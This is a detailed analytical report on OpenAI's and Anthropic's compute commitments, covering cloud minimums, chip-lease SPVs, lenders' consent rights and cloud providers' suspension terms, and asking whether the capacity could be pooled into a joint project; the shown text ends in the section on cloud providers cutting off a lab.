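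OpenAI has a different position at its newest large site, a campus in Ohio, where it will be a tenant. In August 2026 it signed a 20-year lease with SB Energy, a SoftBank company that will own and operate the campus. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) describes plans for a $33 billion power plant and for construction through 2032. The first 800 MW should be ready in 2028. The 10 GW in the title is the planned energy supply, so the computing equipment will draw somewhat less.

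The Ohio lease is also the agreement whose exit terms are best known. Nvidia has given credit support for the first 4.25 GW. It would reportedly also bear SB Energy's losses if OpenAI gave up the campus and nobody else wanted to rent it. If SB Energy has to sell the site, Nvidia would make up any shortfall in value, up to $105 billion. The guarantee shows that SB Energy wanted more security than OpenAI's commitment alone. OpenAI may still have no right to leave, since a guarantee of this kind also protects a landlord against a tenant that stops paying.

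Local opposition could delay sites like this. In the November 2026 midterm elections, voters approved dozens of measures to limit AI construction. Two days later, OpenAI promised to pay for the grid upgrades its data centers need and to protect other electricity users if it cancels a project. It also promised to cut its data centers' power use when demand is high, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*. A project that took over those sites might inherit these promises, so it could not count on full power at every hour.

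### How much of the total is firm?

Published totals for OpenAI's commitments differ by a factor of two. Fortune (2025) reported "up to" $1.4 trillion over eight years, PitchBook analysts (2026) gave about $1.2 trillion, and Tunguz gave $1.15 trillion between 2025 and 2035. But according to B2B News (2026), a document OpenAI showed investors in early 2026 put its compute commitments at $665 billion through 2030.

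The chip deals probably explain much of the gap between Tunguz's $1.15 trillion and OpenAI's own figure of $665 billion. The Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave contracts and Amazon's original one add up to about $610 billion. If Tunguz counts these contracts at the same values, about $540 billion of his total is for Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom, and well over half of that is the Broadcom estimate. The $610 billion and $665 billion are only roughly comparable because they cover different periods, with the Oracle contract running a year or so past 2030.

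In February 2026, OpenAI told investors that it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. Think Intelligence's *OpenAI's Staggering Financial Blueprint* presents this as a sharp cut from $1.4 trillion. Some of the reduction comes from the shorter period. But $1.4 trillion spread evenly over eight years would be $875 billion in the first five, so OpenAI had cut its plans unless it had intended to spend most of the money in the later years. It did so without any reported default, which suggests that much of the $1.4 trillion was never a binding commitment.

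OpenAI's $600 billion spending plan is slightly smaller than its $665 billion of commitments. Both numbers are approximate, and OpenAI told investors that its commitments "are dynamic and may expand significantly". Still, if OpenAI plans to spend less than it has promised, it either has some room to delay or cancel, or is defining the two figures differently.

Suppliers' filings and company statements are the main public evidence about these contracts, and they mostly do not show whether OpenAI can cancel. The Next Web calls the $665 billion "purchase commitments", a term companies often reserve for orders they cannot freely drop. The term suggests firm obligations, but it does not cover penalties or what happens when a supplier delivers late. OpenAI has warned investors that it would suffer if Microsoft "modifies or terminates" their partnership. The warning does not show when Microsoft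 may end the partnership, and a spokesperson called it standard legal language.

A prospectus would probably answer some of these questions, because US companies that sell shares to the public normally have to describe their most important contracts. OpenAI filed one confidentially on June 8, 2026 (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), which lets regulators review it before investors see it. By July OpenAI had not committed to a listing date (PitchBook, 2026), and in early December it still had not published a prospectus. Anthropic's prospectus is public, so outsiders know much more about Anthropic's obligations than about OpenAI's.

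### What OpenAI owns

OpenAI had just over $50 billion in assets at the end of 2025, almost half of it in cash. Its capital spending in the first quarter of 2026 was $46 million. At $35 billion a gigawatt, that would pay for 1.3 MW of data center, less than a thousandth of the capacity OpenAI was then using. It also had no debt, so it had no lenders whose claims could hinder a transfer, though its suppliers' lenders might have such claims.

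Fortune reported that almost $100 billion of OpenAI's planned spending was for backup capacity, to cover unexpected demand from products and research. OpenAI would probably use this capacity itself before lending it to a joint project, because it was saying at the time that demand exceeded the compute available. The backup would still, in principle, be the easiest part of its compute to lend.

OpenAI could come to own more of its compute. It has had Microsoft's approval to build capacity since January 2025, and by that November it was planning its own data centers. Tunguz expects the Broadcom chips to go into both OpenAI's facilities and its partners'. The Ohio site may be the best indication of how much OpenAI intends to own. The lease gives it a building and power for 20 years, during which it would replace the chips several times. Nvidia systems worth hundreds of billions of dollars are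 due to be installed there, but it is not yet clear whether OpenAI, SB Energy or a financing company will own them.

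## What do Anthropic's compute contracts give it?

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26, 2026 and amended it on November 2, 10 and 17. Some figures changed between versions, so it matters which version a total comes from. The share sale closed on November 20 (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic has promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a total of at least $276 billion, which it must pay even if it doesn't use their machines. Its agreements with SpaceX are worth up to $120.5 billion, but either company can end them in the spring of 2027. Much of the rest of its roughly $900 billion in commitments is for chips, buildings and power that Anthropic will lease more directly.

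| Company | Amount | Term | What Anthropic gets | Known exit terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Cloud service | Serious breach that Google fails to fix |
| Google and others | Estimated at $125–150 billion | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Computing on TPUs | Not reported |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Cloud service | Serious breach that Amazon fails to fix |
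| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Cloud service | Serious breach that Microsoft fails to fix; Anthropic can also cancel undelivered parts |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Cloud service on Nvidia chips | 90 days' notice by either side, after initial periods ending in January and March 2027 |
| Broadcom | Probably $125.2 billion in rent | Five years | Lease of chips | Not reported |
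| Lambda | At least $34.9 billion | Not reported | Cloud service | $34.9 billion lapses if Lambda cannot lease a site |
| Nscale | Not reported | Not reported | Cloud service | Depends on Nscale finding finance |
| Akamai | About $11.6 billion | Seven years | Cloud service | Not reported |
| AMD | Not reported | Not reported | Up to 2 GW of chips | Depends on terms for price, finance and capacity |
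| TeraWulf | Not reported | 20 years | Lease of about 401 MW in Kentucky | Not reported |
| Theseus Infrastructure | Not reported | Long-term | Leases of purpose-built data centers | Not reported |

### Minimum payments to three cloud companies

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum under its Google or Amazon contract, it has to pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, spreads the November 2 minimums evenly over each contract. That gives about $16.5 billion a year for Google, $11.0 billion for Amazon and $6.7 billion for Microsoft, for a total of roughly $34 billion a year. Anthropic's entire compute bill was running at about $39 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026.

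Anthropic's commitments have grown quickly. Its deal with Microsoft was for $30 billion of Azure capacity when the companies announced it in November 2025, according to The Next Web's *Amazon puts up to $25 billion more into Anthropic*. The Google minimum rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the prospectus and its first amendment, as Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

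According to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, Anthropic can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and then fails to fix the breach. With Microsoft, it can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. Neither weak demand for Anthropic's models nor a decision to join a shared project would release it from its minimum commitments.

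This makes the contracts expensive to abandon, but Anthropic could still give a joint project priority access to some of its capacity, if the contracts allow it. The supplier would lose no revenue, because Anthropic owes the money however little of the capacity it uses. The project would presumably have to cover the cost of the capacity Anthropic gives up.

The minimums are also a poor guide to when the machines will arrive. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the chips it rents from other companies were behind schedule. If Microsoft misses a delivery to Anthropic, Anthropic can cancel and save money, but it will still be short of chips.

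### The SpaceX agreements

In May 2026, Anthropic signed an agreement to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. They signed more agreements up to October, and Anthropic now expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, which should happen in December.

Neither side can cancel the agreements during their initial periods, which end in January and March 2027. After that, either company can leave on 90 days' written notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculate in *Anthropic, Amended* that one agreement could end by early April and the other by the end of May. Even at the full rate from October 2026 through May 2027, Anthropic would owe only about $25 billion. Most of the $120.5 billion therefore depends on both companies wanting to continue.

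Anthropic probably already relies heavily on SpaceX. It told investors that it bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, at a much higher price than it pays under its multi-year contracts. SpaceX reported $5.03 billion of revenue in the same quarter from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. The two sums are close, though Cape Fear Advisors does not treat them as the same money. If they are the same, about half of Anthropic's compute spending that quarter went to SpaceX. SpaceX's share of Anthropic's capacity would be smaller, because the short-term compute cost more.

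Cape Fear Advisors expect Anthropic to drop SpaceX before its other suppliers, since SpaceX is expensive and Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity. I think SpaceX's right to leave matters more. SpaceX may want the chips for its own lab, and much of Anthropic's replacement capacity is not due until after September 2027. Anthropic says customer demand has consistently exceeded its compute, so losing SpaceX's chips in the spring would leave more of that demand unmet.

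The chips Anthropic gets from SpaceX are the part of its compute that could go to a joint project soonest. SpaceX could take them back by giving notice and then offer them to the project, without breaching a contract or needing Anthropic's consent. Transferring the machines to a new user would take further work.

### How Anthropic Direct differs from a cloud service

Under Anthropic Direct, Anthropic leases the chips itself instead of buying a cloud service, and puts them in dedicated data centers that other companies run for it. It told investors that its strategy was "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments" (accelerators are AI chips). Global Data Center Hub points out that Anthropic can therefore commit to a building years before it chooses which chips to put inside.

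Several companies take part in each site:

- A landlord provides the data center. One is Theseus Infrastructure, which Macquarie (2026) announced in August. Funds managed by Macquarie Asset Management own it together with GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and it will build mainly in the United States at first. Another is TeraWulf, whose 20-year lease covers about 401 MW in Kentucky, with delivery in 2027 and 2028, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

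- A chip lessor provides the racks. Anthropic's equipment leases with Broadcom run for five years. Forlini puts the rent on the five-year leases at $125.2 billion before interest. The financing vehicle AI XPV Platform also leases it more than 1 GW of TPU systems, according to Epoch AI.

- An operator runs the site. Anthropic names Fluidstack as a provider of development and operations. The first Anthropic Direct data center opened in 2026.

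Leasing gives Anthropic more control. It can choose between chip designs when the building is ready, it has a claim to particular racks, and the company running its machines is not developing a rival model.

In return, Anthropic takes on risks that a cloud company would normally carry. It could owe rent on a building before it has chips to fill it. Some of its power and data center arrangements last 20 years, with payments that rise every year. Anthropic must pay even for unused computing under some of them, and must cover fuel costs without a cap. It has also guaranteed up to $500 million of a landlord's power purchases. A 20-year power contract will outlast the first five-year chip leases by 15 years, and Anthropic can't know now what chips it will want after those leases end.

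A joint project could identify these sites more easily than cloud capacity, but it would need to deal with more companies to take one over. If the project already had chips, it could install them in the buildings for which Anthropic has not yet ordered any, provided the landlord agreed and the power was ready. Nobody would have to give up a working cluster, though Anthropic would lose space that it leased in order to grow.

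### Capacity that depends on other conditions

On November 2, Anthropic disclosed about $213.8 billion in commitments that a party could terminate or that depended on a condition, such as a supplier obtaining finance, a site or a permit. This was 24% of its total commitments at that date, and only $4.3 billion of it was due by the end of September 2027.

The smaller suppliers' contracts illustrate these conditions. Lambda has yet to secure the lease on a facility, and if it fails, Anthropic's commitment falls by $34.9 billion. Nscale has promised its "best efforts" to find financing. It will need a lot, because the yearly value of Anthropic's commitment is about 23 times Nscale's revenue, according to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). AMD's deal depends on agreement over pricing, financing and capacity.

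Anthropic warned investors that if its suppliers cannot borrow, the capacity they have promised might be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". A project that took over these contracts would have to wait for the suppliers to deliver. It might get the capacity sooner by lending to the suppliers or guaranteeing their debts.

Even Anthropic's prospectus does not name every supplier. Akamai, best known for delivering web content, disclosed an agreement with Anthropic for about $11.6 billion over seven years, but Anthropic's November 10 amendment doesn't mention Akamai. CoreWeave has described its relationship with Anthropic only in press releases and an investor presentation.

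### What the $900 billion includes

Anthropic put its purchase and lease commitments at $895.4 billion on November 2 and at $900.9 billion on November 10. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) gives the payment schedule for the later figure. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all of the remaining $449 billion falls between 2031 and 2045. About half of the total therefore covers years when today's chips will probably be obsolete.

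| Figure | Date | What it covers | How it relates to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900.9 billion | November 10 | All purchase and lease commitments | The total |
| $276.2 billion | November 2 | Minimums owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft | Mostly or wholly inside |
| $213.8 billion | November 2 | Terminable or conditional agreements | Inside |
| $321.4 billion | June 30 | Signed leases that had not begun | Mostly or wholly inside |
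| $150–175 billion | November 2 | Estimated payments with no fixed amount | Outside |

Without the conditional and terminable agreements, the November 2 total is about $682 billion. This is the best available estimate of Anthropic's firm commitments, though the company has yet to receive most of the capacity. The three cloud minimums account for about $276 billion, and leases and other purchases account for the other $405 billion or so.

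It is unclear how the $321.4 billion of leases fits into this sum. The leases start between 2026 and 2028, so some may have begun since June, and some may be among the conditional agreements. A lease that hasn't started isn't necessarily conditional, because it can already be binding. Anthropic also added about $245 billion of minimum obligations after June 30.

It is less clear where the SpaceX agreements fit in the total. Only $4.3 billion of the conditional and terminable payments is due by September 2027, but SpaceX's capacity would cost about $12 billion in the last four months of that period alone, so most of the SpaceX money must be counted elsewhere in the total or left out. In Cape Fear Advisors' breakdown of the year's payments, about $20 billion remains after subtracting the longer-term and conditional contracts, which is close to what Anthropic would pay SpaceX if it gave notice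 at the first opportunity. My best guess is that Anthropic counted only the months it cannot cancel, in which case the $900 billion leaves out most of the $120.5 billion.

Earlier press totals were lower, partly because the October prospectus left the overall figure blank and reporters had to build their own:

- Forlini's range of $542–567 billion adds the estimated TPU purchases for 2028 to 2031, which Anthropic leaves out of its own total.

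- Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives $475 billion for cloud computing, which includes the SpaceX agreements at their full value, and up to $750 billion with chip leases.

- Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports $800 billion in chip contracts.

Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) estimates that $150–175 billion falls outside the total, which presumably includes those later TPU purchases. Adding this estimate to the $900.9 billion would give more than $1 trillion, but would mix firm commitments with guesses about future deliveries.

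### Can Anthropic pay?

Anthropic can probably meet the next year's payments comfortably. It had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, nearly twice what it owed for the following 12 months. It then raised about $91.6 billion before fees from the share sale, based on the number of shares sold and the $83 price announced in Anthropic (2026). A private placement closed at the same time as the share sale.

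The later years are less secure. Most of Anthropic's customers can cut their spending or leave at short notice, and in June it had only about $10.8 billion of signed business still to deliver. Kahn contrasts these flexible customers with Anthropic's fixed bills, a mismatch that would also affect pooling. If Anthropic moved machines from customers to a joint project, its revenue would fall while its minimum payments stayed the same.

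Anthropic would lose less by contributing research capacity than capacity that serves customers. Downing reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, most of it on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. Lending research machines would not reduce sales immediately, though it would slow work on Anthropic's next models.

### Suppliers that compete, invest and buy

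Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic, compete with it, own shares in it and buy its models. Anthropic told investors that these companies may "gain insight" into its business and compute needs, which "could inform their competitive strategies". A cloud supplier can see roughly how much capacity a lab is ordering and when, which is useful if the supplier is planning a rival model.

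Amazon's and Google's shares give them little formal power over Anthropic. Amazon can own at most 12% of the company and Google at most 14.99%, and both hold nonvoting stock, so neither could use votes to force Anthropic into a joint project or keep it out of one. Microsoft also owns shares, and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a special share, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, can elect and remove a majority of the board.

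Each investor can waive its own cap, so the caps are weaker than they look. They also do not limit how much money an investor has at stake. Amazon has $6.2 billion of old interest-free loans that it could not convert into shares without going over 12%. Anthropic's share price has risen so much that Amazon valued those loans at $146.2 billion at the end of September. It valued its nonvoting preferred stock at another $92.5 billion.

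The loans and preferred stock would convert into about 3.5 billion ordinary shares in full. Anthropic's May funding round valued the company at $965 billion, which implies about 16.4 billion shares at that round's price. Amazon's economic interest may therefore be about a fifth of the company, well above its cap. Amazon has a strong reason to want Anthropic to succeed, even though their AI products compete.

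Further investment in Anthropic comes with conditions that a joint project could disrupt. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more through 2030, but can defer some of it if Anthropic misses its revenue targets. Access to this money also depends on conditions in some of Anthropic's compute agreements with third parties. Amazon's additional $15 billion becomes available in three $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches compute capacity milestones under their commercial agreements. Broadcom has separately agreed to finance up to $42 billion of chip rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

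Transferring compute to a project could cost Anthropic some of this money. With fewer machines to serve customers, Anthropic would find the revenue targets harder to reach, and giving up Amazon capacity might delay the milestones. Google and Amazon could relax the conditions, but Anthropic would have to request this while also asking them, as suppliers, to accept a new user.

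## Who finances the chips and buildings, and what can the lenders block?

The companies that rent compute to OpenAI and Anthropic have often borrowed to buy it, so a supplier may need its lenders' permission before it can accept a different user. The largest example announced so far is a special-purpose vehicle (SPV) that will raise $63 billion, buy chips and networking equipment from Broadcom, and lease them to Anthropic. Its backers announced it on October 26, 2026, the day Anthropic filed its prospectus.

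### How the $63 billion SPV works

The arrangement has four parts, according to Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026):

1. Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley arrange a first-lien loan. The investment firm Blackstone provides the committed part of a second-lien loan. In an arrangement like this both groups have a claim on the same equipment, but the first-lien lenders are ahead in the queue if somebody has to sell it.

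2. The SPV buys the equipment from Broadcom. Deliveries start in 2027.

3. Anthropic leases the equipment. Its rent is the money from which the SPV repays the lenders.

4. Broadcom gives "residual value support" equal to the first-lien loan. Residual value is what used equipment is still worth when a lease ends or fails.

The companies did not publish the size of each loan. KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion* cites two people familiar with the deal, who put the first-lien part at about $43.5 billion, or 69%. The other $19.5 billion or so is presumably mostly or entirely second-lien debt. Apollo (2026), one of the investors in an earlier $35 billion deal for Anthropic, says that deal paid for a little over 1 GW. At the same price per gigawatt, $63 billion would buy roughly 1.8 GW.

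Suppose Anthropic stopped paying soon after delivery, before the SPV had repaid anything, and that Broadcom's support worked like an ordinary guarantee of the first-lien loan. The losses would then depend on what the racks sold for:

| Racks sell for | First-lien lenders receive from the sale | Broadcom pays them | Second-lien lenders receive | Second-lien lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $43.5 billion | Nothing | $6.5 billion | $13.0 billion |
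| $30 billion | $30.0 billion | $13.5 billion | Nothing | $19.5 billion |
| $10 billion | $10.0 billion | $33.5 billion | Nothing | $19.5 billion |

The first-lien lenders get all their money back in every row. They are lending mainly against Broadcom's credit, and secondarily against Anthropic's business or the price of used chips. The second-lien lenders don't have that protection, so they have much more reason to care who uses the racks and pays the rent.

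Broadcom took on a similar role in the $35 billion deal, through the AI XPV Platform. It arranged for an investor to take over its existing agreements for buying the racks and leasing them to Anthropic. Broadcom told its shareholders that its exposure under the guarantee grows as racks arrive, shrinks as Anthropic pays, and can reach at most $29 billion.

The $63 billion deal probably also lets Broadcom take over the lease or have the racks sold. If so, Broadcom would have more influence than the banks over who used the chips after a default, and a joint project that wanted these racks should probably talk to Broadcom first.

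Broadcom could owe up to about $72.5 billion if both deals reached their maximum at once. That is about seven quarters of the cash its business was generating in spring 2026. KSL reported that Moody's, the credit rating agency, regards Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that several such deals in a short period would raise the risk. More deals are likely, since Apollo describes the AI XPV Platform as a way to finance more than 20 GW by 2028 for labs including OpenAI. At the first deal's price per gigawatt, that would cost around $700 billion.

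### Notes in place of rent

Broadcom has also agreed to accept IOUs for some of Anthropic's rent. Under an agreement that took effect on March 31, 2026, Anthropic can issue up to $42 billion of notes to Broadcom. Rijo explains that Anthropic receives no cash for them. Each note replaces a payment of the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes Broadcom under an equipment lease.

The notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the agreement calls a "Breach Period". Anthropic adds the interest to the debt each quarter instead of paying it. A $1 billion note left outstanding for five years would grow to $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%.

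The notes could cover about a third of the $125.2 billion lease, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*. They can convert into Anthropic shares, and Broadcom can bring in a financing partner. Broadcom probably needs a partner or a lot of spare cash, because an SPV cannot repay a bank with Anthropic's notes. If the notes cover racks that an SPV owns, someone other than Anthropic has to pay the SPV in cash.

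Anthropic warned investors that certain defaults under the lease could make a substantial part of its lease obligations due immediately and limit its use of the notes to pay them. If half of the $125.2 billion came due immediately, for example, Anthropic would owe about $63 billion in cash, nearly half of what it held at the end of September 2026. It has already put money into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit and may have to add more.

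Under these terms, if Anthropic handed racks to a joint project without permission, the transfer could count as a default even if the project paid the rent on time.

### Which rights matter for control

Anthropic filed the chip lease and the note agreement with its prospectus, but withheld many commercial terms, including prices. The default terms above are specific to Anthropic, while the rights below are ordinary in American equipment finance, though how strict they are varies among large deals.

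- Liens generally stay with the equipment when it changes hands. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, the set of state laws that governs these loans, a buyer usually takes equipment subject to the lien unless the lender agreed to release it. A project that bought racks from an SPV would therefore need to pay off the loans or get the lenders' agreement.

- Equipment leases commonly say where the equipment must stay and restrict subleasing. If Anthropic's staff ran the project's training jobs on its leased racks, Anthropic would probably still be the user. If the project's own staff ran the machines and locked Anthropic out, the lessor could reasonably treat that as a sublease.

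- Lenders to an SPV usually forbid it to cancel the customer's lease, cut the rent or accept a new customer without their consent. This is their most direct veto over pooling, because it applies even when the SPV itself is willing. Where many lenders share a loan, a majority can often approve small changes, but a cut in what they are owed or the release of nearly all the collateral typically needs every affected lender.

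- Default clauses cover more than missed rent. They often include insolvency, lapsed insurance, an unauthorized transfer and failure to pay some other large debt. A lab that broke one agreement in order to join a project could find itself in default on several.

- After a default, a lender can repossess the equipment and sell it. The Uniform Commercial Code allows this without a court order if the lender can do it peacefully. A lender normally has no such right while the borrower and the lessee keep to their agreements.

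Before a default, lenders can block a transfer of the chips but cannot redirect them. Even if all the lenders supported a joint project, they could not assign Anthropic's racks to it.

Repossession is also awkward in practice because the racks stand in someone else's building. Chip lenders often ask the landlord to agree to let them in and to waive any claim on the racks for unpaid rent. A rack is worth much less in a warehouse than in a hall with power and cooling, so a lender would usually prefer to leave it in place and find another tenant.

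A data center lease normally requires the landlord's consent before the tenant can sublet or assign it, and the landlord may in turn need its construction lenders' consent. At the sites where Anthropic leases from Fluidstack, and Fluidstack leases from a project company, a newcomer could need approval from both landlords. Without it, the newcomer could take over the chip lease and still have no right to the hall where the chips are running.

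Replacing the party that receives the rent is much easier than replacing the party that pays it. Broadcom transferred its purchase agreements and leases to an investor in June 2026, and Anthropic remained the customer. Financiers expect to buy and sell the rights to these payments, so they write contracts that make transfers simple, but they have no similar reason to make it simple for a lab to leave.

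### How other suppliers borrow

CoreWeave has used chip-backed loans for years. It typically puts chips and the related customer contracts into a subsidiary, which borrows against both. In July 2025 it announced a $2.6 billion loan of this kind to supply OpenAI. The lenders have a claim on the chips and on the money the customer owes, so CoreWeave would have to check what it had promised them before giving the chips to another customer.

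In October 2025 Meta brought in outside money for its Hyperion campus in Louisiana by forming a joint venture with funds managed by Blue Owl to develop it. The funds own 80% and Meta owns 20%. Meta leases the campus for an initial term of four years, but it has guaranteed part of the campus's value for the first 16 years of operation, so leaving early could be expensive. The joint venture owns the buildings and the long-lived power and cooling equipment. Meta would still own any chips it buys and installs there, and it could presumably use them for a joint project without asking Blue Owl, unless the lease limits how it uses the site.

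xAI, now SpaceXAI, used a structure closer to Anthropic's. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that investors were raising $20 billion for an SPV that would buy Nvidia chips for Colossus 2 and rent them to xAI for five years. Nvidia planned to invest up to $2 billion. SpaceX has since rented part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. If any of the SPV's chips were in that part, either the lease already allowed outside users or the investors agreed to one. That would suggest that financiers can tolerate a new user when the original customer still owes them the rent.

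Oracle relies more on its own credit. It raised $20 billion by selling debt and shares in November 2026, and it also has vendor financing (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). Ordinary corporate bondholders are owed their money whoever uses the chips, and they rarely have a say in who a company's customers are. Vendors that extend credit may want a lien on the equipment they supply.

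So Oracle's bondholders are less of an obstacle than the lenders to an SPV, but Oracle itself still needs the income. It does not expect to generate more cash than it spends until the second half of its 2028 fiscal year, so it could hardly release OpenAI from a $300 billion contract to serve a customer that might not pay.

### Why lenders care who the customer is

An SPV has no other business to fall back on. It has equipment that loses value quickly and a customer's promise to pay rent. Lenders therefore set the loan's size and interest rate by judging how likely that customer is to keep paying for the whole lease.

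Replacing the customer changes the risk after the lenders have priced the loan. If the second-lien lenders would lose their whole $19.5 billion in a default, each extra percentage point in the yearly chance of default would cost them about $195 million a year on average. Even if the joint project produced enormous benefits, the lenders would collect the same interest while bearing the extra risk. They would want a higher rate, a fee or a guarantee, and a lender whose signature was essential could hold out for more than its share.

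If the project failed after the lab had moved its work elsewhere, the lenders might have trouble finding another tenant, because fewer companies have software ready for TPUs than for Nvidia's chips. Broadcom's support shifts most of this risk from the first-lien lenders to Broadcom.

Keeping Anthropic liable for the rent while the project used the machines would help, because lenders would have two sources of payment. But Anthropic would find it harder to pay if it gave up machines that serve its customers. Broadcom told investors in April 2026 that Anthropic's use of its expanded capacity was "dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success". A project that ended the commercial race between labs could leave Anthropic with little to sell, which would make its promise to pay worth less to lenders.

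### Would a government guarantee satisfy them?

The $63 billion deal is some evidence that a strong guarantor can settle lenders' doubts, because its lenders are financing the same chips for the same customer with different protection. 杨 explains in *四大华尔街巨头630亿美元豪掷Anthropic算力，博通为芯片残值托底* that Broadcom would bear the first-lien lenders' losses if the equipment fell in value. In an early October headline, Wallstreetcn, the same Chinese news site, described the first-lien debt as resting on Broadcom's credit and the junior debt as having to wait for Anthropic's share sale. The lenders Broadcom protected apparently had less need to see whether Anthropic could raise money.

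A federal guarantee would be stronger than Broadcom's. The first-lien lenders would have a safer loan at the same interest rate, and the second-lien lenders would gain even more because Broadcom's support does not cover them. Broadcom might be glad to hand over a liability of up to $43.5 billion. If the guarantee covered both loans in full, a lender that cared only about repayment would seem to have little reason to refuse, except to bargain for a fee.

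Lenders would want the guarantee to cover on-time rent payments as well as any final loss. They would also want to be able to claim without first repossessing the racks, because they probably couldn't remove them from a secure government facility. They would value the guarantee less if Congress had to renew it every year. Congress would need to authorize the guarantee, but federal budget rules would count its expected cost rather than the full $63 billion. If expected losses were 10%, that cost would be $6.3 billion.

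If the government instead took the racks and wiped out the liens, the lenders might have a claim for compensation, so a guarantee could be cheaper. Paying off the loans and borrowing again at the government's own interest rate might also be cheaper, depending on any early repayment fees.

A federal guarantee would do less for parties that want something besides repayment. Anyone holding Broadcom's convertible notes could profit if Anthropic's shares rose, and a promise to repay the notes would not replace that chance. Landlords might object to new security rules or heavier use of the site's power. KSL reported that Broadcom expects Anthropic to be its largest compute customer in 2027, so Broadcom would worry about future orders if the project took over Anthropic's work.

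A clear federal guarantee would probably satisfy most lenders whose loans depend on a lab's rent. But the project would still have no right to use the racks unless Anthropic, which would still hold the lease, agreed to share it or give it up.

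## Can a cloud provider cut off or redirect a lab's compute?

A cloud provider can stop a lab's work within minutes because it runs the machines, whereas a lender can do little to a lab that pays its rent. But the provider's contract may not allow a shutdown, and the provider may not be able to afford one. Redirecting the machines to another user is harder, because the provider also has to end the lab's right to use them.

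### What a provider can do to the machines

A cloud provider can cut off a customer by revoking its access in the control software. A provider that runs its own data center could also turn off the power or disconnect the network, but it hardly ever needs to, because revoking access works just as well. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist et al., 2024) rates cutting off an account as "highly feasible" and notes that providers already do it widely. A provider can also restrict a customer without cutting it off, by shutting down one job, slowing the customer's access or reducing its number of machines.

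Cloud providers have limited knowledge of the work they would be stopping. Heim and colleagues think data collected for billing and maintenance would probably let a provider distinguish a large training run from inference and estimate how much computing it used. To identify a particular model, the provider would need to see the customer's code or data. Amazon could therefore stop all of Anthropic's work on its machines more easily than it could stop one model.

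Cutting off a lab does not immediately free the chips it was using. According to an answer on AWS re:Post, the support forum of Amazon Web Services (AWS), a suspended customer cannot reach its stored data or running machines, but AWS does not immediately delete the data or shut the machines down. To redirect the chips, a provider would have to end the lab's jobs, clear the machines and install the new user's software. The new user would not get the lab's models, which would still belong to the lab.

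A provider can also hold a lab back without cutting it off, by delivering new capacity late or giving the first chips to its own AI teams. In July 2024 Microsoft told investors that it was "constrained on AI capacity", and that October The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was too slow in supplying servers. Both appear in *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report. In January 2025 Microsoft gave up its exclusivity over OpenAI's new capacity. The shortage presumably slowed OpenAI, but it probably also helped OpenAI win the freedom to buy elsewhere. Microsoft may just have been short of chips, and outsiders would find it hard to tell a deliberate delay from a real shortage.

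Google openly puts DeepMind's research first and has rationed Meta's use of Gemini, but in neither case did it take back chips it had promised to another lab.

### What the standard terms allow

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft each publish the terms on which they may suspend an ordinary customer.

| Provider | Main grounds for suspension | Notice | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Security risk, harm to other customers, legal liability, possible fraud, serious breach, unpaid bills, insolvency | Suspension can start as soon as AWS gives notice | AWS can end the contract if the customer does not fix the problem within 30 days |
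| Google Cloud | Breach of the acceptable-use policy or other restrictions, threats to its services or customers, suspected intrusion, legal requirements, late payment | 24 hours to correct an acceptable-use violation; Google can act immediately on several other grounds | Google must lift the suspension once the customer has corrected the violation or the cause has passed |
| Microsoft | Breach of the acceptable-use policy | Reasonable notice, unless Microsoft believes it must act immediately | Microsoft may suspend only as much as is reasonably necessary |

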